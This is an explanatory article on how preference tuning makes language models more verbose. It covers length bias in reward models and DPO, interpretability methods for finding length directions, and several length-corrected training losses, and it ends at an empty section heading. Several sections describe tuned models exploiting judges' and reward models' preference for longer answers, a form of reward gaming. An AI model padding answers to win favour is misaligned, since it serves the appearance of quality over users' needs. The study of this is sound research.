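# How preference-tuned language models represent the length and verbosity of their answers

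## What would it mean for a language model to represent the length of its answer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that were trained further, first on example answers and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) points out that this last stage, called preference tuning, tends to make answers longer without necessarily making them better. Training changes only the network's weights, so the cause of the longer answers must be in the weights, and its effects should be detectable in the numbers the network computes as it writes. Researchers have started to look for them there.

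### How an answer gets its length

A model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. At each step, the network takes in the prompt and everything written so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. The answer ends when the software draws the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which is one entry in the vocabulary. Some models have several such tokens, and the probability of stopping at a given point is the sum of their probabilities there. If the software doesn't draw an end token, the answer is cut off at the maximum length set by the operator, and we can't tell how long it would otherwise have been.

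An answer's length is the number of times this loop runs, and no separate setting controls it. A small shift in the stopping probability can add up over hundreds of steps. Chance also affects length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers to each of a set of grade-school maths problems from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. With the same prompt and weights each time, a typical answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens, when answers to these problems average around 227 tokens.

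Still, a model could carry some estimate of length as it writes, and it could estimate several different things. It might track how many tokens the answer has already used, or how many are left, which Merzouk and colleagues write as $r_t = T - t$, where $T$ is the total number of tokens and $t$ the current position. At the end of the prompt, before the answer has begun, the estimate could only be a forecast of $T$. A model might also represent that the user asked for a short answer without representing any number. A model could have one of these representations without the others, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the rest.

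### Length and verbosity

Response length here means the number of tokens a model writes before it ends its answer, and verbosity means length beyond what the content needs. Suppose someone asks how many days a leap year has. A model could answer, "A leap year has 366 days." It could also answer, "Great question! A leap year is a special kind of year. An ordinary year has 365 days, but a leap year has 366 days. So, to sum up, there are 366 days in a leap year. Let me know if you would like to hear more about calendars!" Both answers are correct, but the first uses 6 words and the second uses 48. Nearly all of the extra words are greeting, repetition and an offer of more.

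A list of every leap year since 1900 is fairly long but need not be verbose. Most experiments measure length as a rough proxy for verbosity, because counting tokens is much easier than judging how many the content needs. A judge has a length bias if it prefers the longer of two equally good answers because of its length.

### The residual stream and directions in it

At every token position, each layer of the network produces a vector of numbers, the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B that vector has 4,096 entries. It starts out as an embedding, a stored vector for the token at that position. A stack of layers then works on it, and each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at one position on its own. Neither part overwrites what it finds. Each one adds its output to the running vector:

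$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its output but before the MLP has. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any layer, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

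They also note that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect any single entry of the vector to mean something by itself. If the stream carries a property, it is natural to look for it in a combination of entries, represented by a direction, or unit vector, $u$. The projection $u \cdot h$ then measures how strongly the property is present in $h$.

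A language model scores each token in its vocabulary by the dot product of the network's final vector with a stored vector for that token. The end-of-sequence (EOS) token has a stored vector too, so the last layer of every model contains a direction that raises the score for stopping. This direction follows from the architecture, so finding it wouldn't show that the model represents the length of its answer. The more interesting possibility is that earlier layers carry information about length long before the answer ends.

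The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store properties as directions. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matches the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. The strong version is false, because language models represent the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral, and an older type of network stores token position in concentric shells. Length is a count of tokens, so the last two exceptions are some reason to doubt that models represent it along a straight line.

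The weak version has the opposite problem, because no single failure can refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to be about one model, one layer, one precisely defined feature and one set of texts. A small model trained on records of the board game Othello shows how much the definition matters. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers probed for "mine or yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. Similarly, failing to find a representation of total length would not show whether the model represents the number of tokens remaining.

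### Finding, adding and removing a direction

A linear probe is the simplest way to look. Researchers freeze the model, run it over many texts, record the activations $h$ together with the known value of the property, and fit

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

so that the prediction $\hat{y}$ comes as close as possible to the true value. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ belong to the probe. Because the probe can only take a weighted sum, it has little room to work out the answer for itself from unrelated clues.

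A difference in means needs no fitting. It takes the average activation over one group of texts, subtracts the average over another, and scales the result to length 1:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{long}} - \bar{h}_{\text{short}}, \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

What such a direction represents depends on which groups are compared. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one told the model to be brief (or detailed). They took the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token and averaged it over many pairs, so that the topics cancelled out. The resulting direction represents a request for brevity, and may differ from the direction a probe would find for token count.

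Once there is a direction, researchers can add it to the activations while the model writes, which is steering, or take it out, which is null-space projection:

$$\text{steering: } \tilde{h} = h + \alpha u \qquad\qquad \text{null-space projection: } \tilde{h} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the opposite way. In the second formula, $p$ is the unit vector in the direction to remove. The formula sets the component of $h$ along $p$ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

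A toy model with only two activations makes all this concrete. Say that two short answers of 100 tokens have activations (1, 0) and (1, 2), and two long answers of 400 tokens have (4, 4) and (4, 6). The group means are (1, 1) and (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $u$ = (0.6, 0.8). A least-squares probe on the same four answers gets $w$ = (100, 0) and $b$ = 0, because the first entry alone predicts the length perfectly. Now take a new answer with activation (2, 1):

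| Operation | Activation | Projection onto $u$ | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 200 tokens |
| Steering with $\alpha$ = 5 | (5, 5) | 7 | 500 tokens |
| Null-space projection along $u$ | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 80 tokens |

The probe and the difference in means found different directions in the same data. The probe did not use the second entry because it could predict length without it. The difference in means included everything that differed on average between the groups, so if the second entry happened to track bullet points, steering along $u$ would add bullet points as well as length.

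Removing the probe's direction from the four original answers leaves their second entries, which are 0 and 2 for the short answers and 4 and 6 for the long ones. A new probe could still predict length quite well from those entries. Removing $u$ instead puts the short and long answers on the same two points, so no probe can tell them apart and the 80 tokens in the table are meaningless. A common way to remove the information that one probe misses is iterative null-space projection, which trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats until new probes fail. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) shows that this procedure also makes random changes to the activations, and that two alternatives are more precise. One of them, mean projection, removes the difference in means, as in the toy example.

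### Three standards of evidence

Claims that a language model represents the length of its answer come in three strengths. The weakest is that length can be decoded from the model's activations. A stronger claim is that changing how the activations encode length changes the model's behaviour. The strongest is that the unmodified model uses this encoding.

Decoding is the weakest because researchers train the probe separately, on activations from a finished model. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a good score shows a correlation between the activations and the property. It doesn't show that the model uses the property to make predictions. The score can even reflect the probe more than the model, if the probe has memorised its training examples. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the labels and training again. If the probe does nearly as well on the shuffled labels,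 its original score is not good evidence that it found the property. Some questions also call for long answers, so a probe that has only picked up on the topic will predict length better than chance. Researchers therefore need to compare the probe's predictions with predictions from the wording of the prompt to see how much the activations add.

Steering is a stronger test because the researcher changes the activations while keeping the prompt, weights and random seed fixed, so any systematic difference in length must come from that change. A direction that correlates with length but has no effect on later layers would fail this test.

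But changing an answer's length by steering along a direction does not show that the model uses that direction when it is not steered. A large $\alpha$ can drive the activations to values they never reach in ordinary use, and the direction may also represent other properties that affect length. Strong steering in any direction might also disrupt the text and change its length by accident, so experiments need a comparison with steering by the same amount in random directions. Merzouk and colleagues, who steer along the direction they found with a probe, acknowledge that they did not run this comparison and that their result leaves open whether the unsteered model uses that direction.

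Failure to steer is also hard to interpret. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 behaviours in one chat model and found that steering worked less reliably where examples with and without the behaviour overlapped along the steering direction. He takes this to mean that a single line approximated those behaviours poorly; the model might well represent them in some other shape.

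To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to work with the values the model itself produces along it. They can remove those values and see whether behaviour changes, or they can use activation patching, which copies the component along the direction from one run into another, say from a run that led to a long answer into one that was heading for a short answer. Use is the strongest of the three because it more or less implies the other two. If a model's stopping depends on its own activity along a direction, then that activity must carry information about length, and changing it must change the answer. But a direction can carry information about length, or change the answer when researchers alter it, without the model using it to decide when to stop. Lee and colleagues distinguish only between the formation of a representation and its use, and they count steering as a test of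 use. For length, the three-way distinction is worth keeping because of the gap that Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge.

A model may make little use of information that a probe can decode from it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. A linear probe identified whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They then removed that information by iterative null-space projection. When the word was visible to BERT, its accuracy at predicting the word went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell by less than a point. With the word visible, removing fine-grained part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 56.5%,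 so much of that damage was specific to parts of speech.

Their result for grammatical relations shows why the random comparison matters. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 7.1%. Removing 738 random dimensions left accuracy at just 12.3%, so the fall to 7.1% is not decisive on its own.

A model may use a representation of length even if removing that representation leaves its behaviour unchanged. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a network may hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy may have no effect. They recommend using probes to suggest hypotheses and causal experiments to test them.

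### The stages of training

These methods work on any language model, tuned or not. Connecting a length direction with preference tuning also requires knowing what each stage of training rewards.

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on example answers, again by next-token prediction. Because the examples include their endings, this stage also teaches the model where answers usually stop.

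Preference tuning then replaces examples with comparisons. In the standard recipe, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay it out, the SFT model produces two answers to a prompt $x$ and a person marks one as better. Call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. Developers train a reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$, with weights $\phi$, to give each answer a score, by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

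$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collected comparisons, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a gap in scores into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and if the gap is 1, the higher-scoring answer gets 73%. Only the gap matters, so if longer answers are preferred slightly more often in the data, a reward model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores, whatever the reason for the preference. Developers usually build the reward model by adding a linear layer with a single output to the SFT model. The score therefore has the same form as a linear probe, $w \cdot h + b$, on the final activations.

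Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model itself to earn high scores:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and the average is now over answers that this model generates. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the trained model differs from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. Without this penalty, training could push the model toward strange answers on which the reward model's scores are worthless.

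Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry loss, which compares two answers to the same prompt, that term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model alone:

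$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The implicit reward of an answer is $\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the implicit reward is a sum with one term per token, including the end token. For example, if $\beta$ = 0.1 and tuning makes every token of a 100-token answer about 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 22,000 times more likely, and its implicit reward is 1.

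None of these formulas has a term for length. Park and colleagues had to add a penalty proportional to the number of tokens to make a version of DPO that limits length.

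## Why does preference training make answers longer?

Preference training could make answers longer for three reasons, and there is evidence for each. People and AI judges may prefer longer answers, a reward model may exaggerate that preference, or the way the loss is calculated may affect long and short answers differently.

### How much of the reward is length

The first RLHF papers reported that answers grew longer, but mostly dismissed this as a quirk of the reinforcement learning algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the apparent improvement was due to length. They ran standard RLHF, with proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the reinforcement learning algorithm, on Llama-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used three settings. In WebGPT, people had compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer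 to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on StackExchange. In RLCD, the preferences were synthetic, and a model wrote the worse answers under instructions such as to be unhelpful.

In one study, answers got longer after PPO in every setting. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, the study sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. If tuning had also improved the answers in other ways, rewards should have risen within the bins. These within-bin gains made up only 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit before tuning and had little room to grow. The 2% figure is somewhat unreliable because answers before and after tuning hardly overlapped in length. Tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and raised the share on WebGPT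 to 15%, but length still accounted for most of the gain.

They then threw away the reward model and rewarded nothing but length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens, with $L$ set to 156 on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. It contains no information about what the answer says. As a further comparison, they drew eight answers from the untuned SFT model and kept the longest. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, running on OpenAI's models, compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the SFT model:

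| Setting | SFT model | PPO with a reward model | PPO with the length reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens, wins 58% | 118 tokens, wins 56% | 141 tokens, wins 48% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens, wins 58% | 252 tokens, wins 59% | 249 tokens, wins 57% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens, wins 63% | 98 tokens, wins 64% | 117 tokens, wins 52% |

The length reward did about as well as the reward models. On WebGPT and RLCD, the judges probably weren't just favoring long answers, because the longest of eight answers (last column) was longer than the answers from length-only PPO and did much worse. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive padding would take the model far from the SFT model and incur a large penalty, so the model may gain length by writing more descriptive answers instead. Without the penalty, the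 length reward won only 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. If this explanation is right, rewarding length alone can also change what a model writes, and a direction that separates tuned from untuned answers might represent descriptiveness as much as length.

### Reward models exaggerate the preference

To find out what makes answers longer, the same team changed one part of the pipeline at a time. In PPO, they tried a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, rescaled rewards, and leaving out very long answers. Most of these changes made answers shorter than ordinary PPO did, but none made them as short as the SFT model's, and several runs did not increase the reward at all.

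The reward models mattered more. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The underlying preferences favor length much less, with the longer answer winning in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs respectively. On WebGPT, the reward model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than always picking the longer one.

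A mild imbalance in the data may produce such a strong correlation because length seems to be one of the few things about these preferences that is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The preferred answer was longer in most of the pairs that the model got confidently right, and shorter in most of those it got confidently wrong.

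The obvious remedy is to balance the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, although the data no longer favoured length. Balancing worked best on Stack, where PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model. The simulated annotators preferred these answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. This is the best evidence that the reward model was the main source of the growth in length, since the growth reversed under the same algorithm, but it happened in only one of the three settings.

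Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, independently found the same problem that month. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data, in which people compared replies from an AI assistant, and its scores rose with length across 4,000 answers from an SFT model. To fix this, they trained two reward models together and combined their outputs. One was a normal model with 7 billion parameters. The other had only 560 million, and they added noise to its inputs so that it could learn little except length. Once the small model had learned the length preference, they discarded it and used the large one for PPO.

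PPO with an ordinary reward model made one SFT model's answers 34% longer. With the corrected reward model, they became 14% longer, and human annotators preferred these shorter answers 57% of the time, counting ties as half. The team also removed the KL penalty on a summarisation task, which made the summaries more than four times as long, so the penalty normally prevents a lot of growth in length.

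These reward models are old and small, and some newer ones give longer answers lower scores, so learning from comparisons does not inevitably produce the exaggeration.

### DPO lengthens answers without a reward model

One might expect DPO to avoid the problem, because it trains the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons. Park and colleagues found that it doesn't. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two datasets where preferred answers were only slightly longer:

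| Dataset | Preferred answers, mean length | Rejected answers, mean length |
|---|---|---|
| HH (dialogue) | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens |

On HH, the difference of 4 tokens is tiny compared with the standard deviation of about 74. But after DPO, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. They were even longer at smaller values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from the reference model.

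Answers also grew longer early in training. In one HH run, they were almost twice as long as the SFT model's after a tenth of the first pass through the data. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point, but length kept growing. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias toward longer answers and then fails to learn subtler preferences.

The implicit reward, which gives some idea of what the model learned, had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset. But length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on answers the tuned models wrote. Checking the training data would therefore not have revealed the bias, which appeared only on the longer and less familiar answers that DPO led to.

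But some of that contrast comes from the measure itself. When a tuned model writes an answer, it draws each token from its own probabilities. The average log-ratio at each step is then a KL divergence, which is never negative, so every extra token tends to add to the implicit reward. In answers from the dataset, extra tokens tend to lower it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that preferred answers resemble what the reference model would write, so their average log-ratio is roughly a negative KL divergence. Any model that has moved away from its reference should therefore show some correlation between implicit reward and length on its own answers, whether or not it learned to prefer longer ones. This may be why Park and colleagues found the correlation even in models they had trained with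 a length penalty.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues repeats the analysis on the TL;DR data with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, fitting

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \hat{\gamma}\,|y| + \epsilon$$

to each model's own answers to new prompts. Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer, $\hat{\gamma}$ the fitted slope and $\epsilon$ whatever length fails to explain. Length explained much more of the variance in the 1-billion model than in the two larger ones. At every size, it also explained more when the model had stayed closer to its reference. The built-in drift should have the opposite effect, since it gets stronger as a model moves away.

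They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, or one that can change little during training, relies on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad. This fits the early growth in the HH run and the reward models whose confident predictions were mostly based on length. But they tested only small models from one family, and the trend with size is some reason to expect a weaker effect in large ones.

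### How the loss can favour length

So far, the longer answers could be explained entirely by a small imbalance in the data that training amplifies. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO's loss adds a bias of its own, because the implicit reward has one term per token. In the earlier example, where $\beta$ = 0.1 and tuning made every token about 10% more likely, a 100-token answer had an implicit reward of 1. A 200-token answer would have a reward of 2, so the loss would give the longer answer a 73% chance of being the preferred one, although tuning changed the tokens of both answers equally. The model would therefore seem to have learned from the pair if the longer answer was preferred, and to have made a mistake if the shorter one was.

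The example depends on the log-ratios being positive. If tuning had made every token 10% less likely, the rewards would be −2 and −1, and the longer answer would get the lower reward. This case is realistic, since Rafailov and colleagues note that several groups have seen the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected answers fall during DPO. The sum makes the loss sensitive to length, but it doesn't always push towards longer answers.

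The gradient shows more clearly where a push could come from. Write $\Delta$ for the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. For one pair, a training step moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\right]$$

where $y_{w,t}$ and $y_{l,t}$ are the tokens at position $t$ in the two answers, and each probability still depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so $\Delta$ is 0 and every pair has the same weight. If the winner has 200 tokens and the loser 100, the step contains 200 pushes up and 100 pushes down, and the end token gets only one push in each answer. If the shorter answer wins, most of the pushes are downward. They make the long answer less likely, but do less to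 teach the model the short one.

Lu and colleagues say that pairs with a long winner also contribute more because their rewards are too high. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ works against this because it shrinks as the gap grows. A pair with a gap of 1 has a weight of 0.27, down from 0.5 at the start of training. The argument from the sum is therefore strongest early in training, which is when Park and colleagues saw answers grow fastest.

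A related argument from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, is less convincing. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each answer, and find that the two derivatives have the ratio

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

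The gradient above favours the longer answer only because its sum has more terms. They argue that the longer answer dominates the update because its probability is very small, since each token multiplies the total by a number below 1. But a given change in the weights also moves a small probability by a correspondingly small amount. The two effects cancel, which is why both sums have the same factor in front.

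Lu and colleagues tested how answer length affects DPO training by making two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a popular set of about 60,000 comparisons. The longer answer always won in one subset, and the shorter answer always won in the other. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model on each. The model trained on long winners averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks, compared with 40.6 for the model trained on short winners, whose instruction-following score fell from 37.2 before DPO to 6.0. When they changed the loss so that both answers in a pair contributed the same number of tokens, the short-winner model averaged 49.7. Most of the damage therefore came from how the loss handled short winners rather than from the content of those answers.

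### Four ways to correct for length

Park and colleagues subtract a cost of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and then derive DPO again. The result, R-DPO, adds one term to the gap inside the loss:

$$\Delta_{\text{R-DPO}} = \Delta + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

The plus sign penalizes length by giving long winners a head start, which lowers their weight in training. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, a winner that is 100 tokens longer than the loser starts with a gap of 1, so the pair's weight is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs where the shorter answer won. On HH and TL;DR, R-DPO kept answers close to the SFT model's length. A high $\beta$ in ordinary DPO can also keep answers short, but at the same length R-DPO's win rates were better by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR.

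SamPO, the correction from Lu and colleagues, uses the same number of tokens from each answer. If one answer has 200 tokens and the other 100, SamPO draws 100 tokens at random from the longer answer and adds up the log-ratios of only those tokens. In the example above, both answers then have a reward of 1 and the gap disappears.

LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, gives less weight to the tokens in the longer answer that go beyond the length of the shorter one. It multiplies their log-probabilities by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha$ = 1 the method is ordinary DPO, and at $\alpha$ = 0 the extra tokens don't count. The best values for three chat models were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Ignoring the extra tokens completely gave worse results, so some of what people like about longer answers seems to be in the additional text.

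Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and use the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

They also require the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by a fixed margin. Without the division by $|y|$, the model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark of 805 questions on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

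That collapse supports the argument from the sum less strongly than it may appear to, because DPO differs from SimPO without the division. DPO uses the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. A long answer has a low probability under both, so the ratio cancels part of the effect. Meng and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability in the trained models, and found 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. But DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's, so this correlation is a poor predictor of answer length.

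Liu and colleagues compared all four corrections on the same models, trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows the average length on AlpacaEval 2, with the length-controlled win rate in brackets. The "base" column is for a base model that they put through SFT themselves.

| Training | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 167 tokens (8.4%) | 326 tokens (38.3%) | 373 tokens (34.1%) |
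| DPO | 235 tokens (12.6%) | 393 tokens (40.2%) | 437 tokens (35.6%) |
| R-DPO | 155 tokens (12.2%) | 318 tokens (41.1%) | 365 tokens (38.9%) |
| SamPO | 200 tokens (14.6%) | 368 tokens (40.8%) | 399 tokens (37.1%) |
| SimPO | 194 tokens (10.0%) | 374 tokens (39.1%) | 430 tokens (35.1%) |
| LD-DPO | 144 tokens (16.8%) | 308 tokens (44.0%) | 356 tokens (40.9%) |

LD-DPO has the shortest answers and the best scores, but the team that invented it also ran the comparison and tried ten values of $\alpha$ for it. The teams that invented SamPO and SimPO also trained the rivals that those methods beat. The lengths are more informative than the ranking. All four corrections made answers shorter than DPO did on these models, and two made them shorter than the starting models' answers.

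The sum over tokens probably contributes to the growth in answer length under DPO, but experiments with SamPO and a variant of it don't settle how much. SamPO should remove the growth caused by the sum and leave any growth caused by a preference for length in the data. Across the six models that Liu and colleagues tested, it removed between a tenth and three fifths of the growth. When Lu and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model, DPO lengthened answers from 262 to 372 tokens, and SamPO lengthened them to 339, which is 30% less growth. A variant that averaged the log-ratios instead of sampling tokens lengthened them only to 283, about 80% less growth than DPO. Both variants take away the longer answer's advantage in token count, so the gap between them is hard to explain.

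Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LD-DPO's correction applied only to the rejected answers. The average answer length fell from 393 to 351 tokens, almost exactly as much as when they corrected only the preferred answers. This doesn't fit the simple picture of pushes up and down, because the correction weakens the downward push on long rejected answers and so should make the model's answers longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the correction redirects training towards the short preferred answer.

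The corrections can also shorten answers too much. On the HH data, Lu and colleagues found that SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens, against 250 for DPO and 113 for SamPO. In one case, SimPO answered only "Sure!" where the dataset's preferred reply offered to send some links. On TL;DR, however, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54.

DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. Three experiments applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with different results. In the table above, DPO made the model's answers 21% longer. Lu and colleagues used the same preference data and saw almost no change (421 tokens before, 422 after). Meng and colleagues had the model generate its own pairs of answers, which a separate model then ranked, and its answers became 3% shorter. Meta had already preference-tuned this model, so it may have had less to gain from longer answers. That wouldn't explain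 why the two experiments on the same data disagree, which is presumably due to details of training or evaluation. A study of what DPO does to a model's activations therefore has to check that the answers got longer.

### What recent recipes do

Dividing by length has since become a standard option. *OLMo 2*, a fully open family of models, used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applies this version to six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It also describes ordinary DPO as inherently length-normalised, which is wrong because the log-ratio in the DPO formula is a sum over tokens. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats the two as separate settings, with the sum as standard DPO and the average as the OLMo version. For OLMo 2 it sets $\beta$ to 5, far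 above the usual 0.1, because averages are much smaller than sums. With these values, the two versions give each token the same weight in a 50-token answer, but in a 500-token answer the averaged version gives each token a tenth of the weight it has in the summed version.

The developers also corrected the data for the next generation of these models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, preference data often leads to overly verbose answers. For many pairs in the chat models' training data, the preferred answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. No judge compares the two answers, so if the larger model tends to write more, the preferred answers will tend to be longer. For other pairs, an AI judge chose the preferred answer, so the judge's own preferences also affect the data.

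The developers reduced the length bias in this data before running DPO. The resulting model wrote shorter answers and scored lower on some benchmarks, but it was the better starting point for the reinforcement learning that followed. Verbosity was therefore still a problem for DPO in late 2025, and a developer who chose the model with the best scores straight after DPO could easily have kept a more verbose one.

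### Reasoning models grow for other reasons

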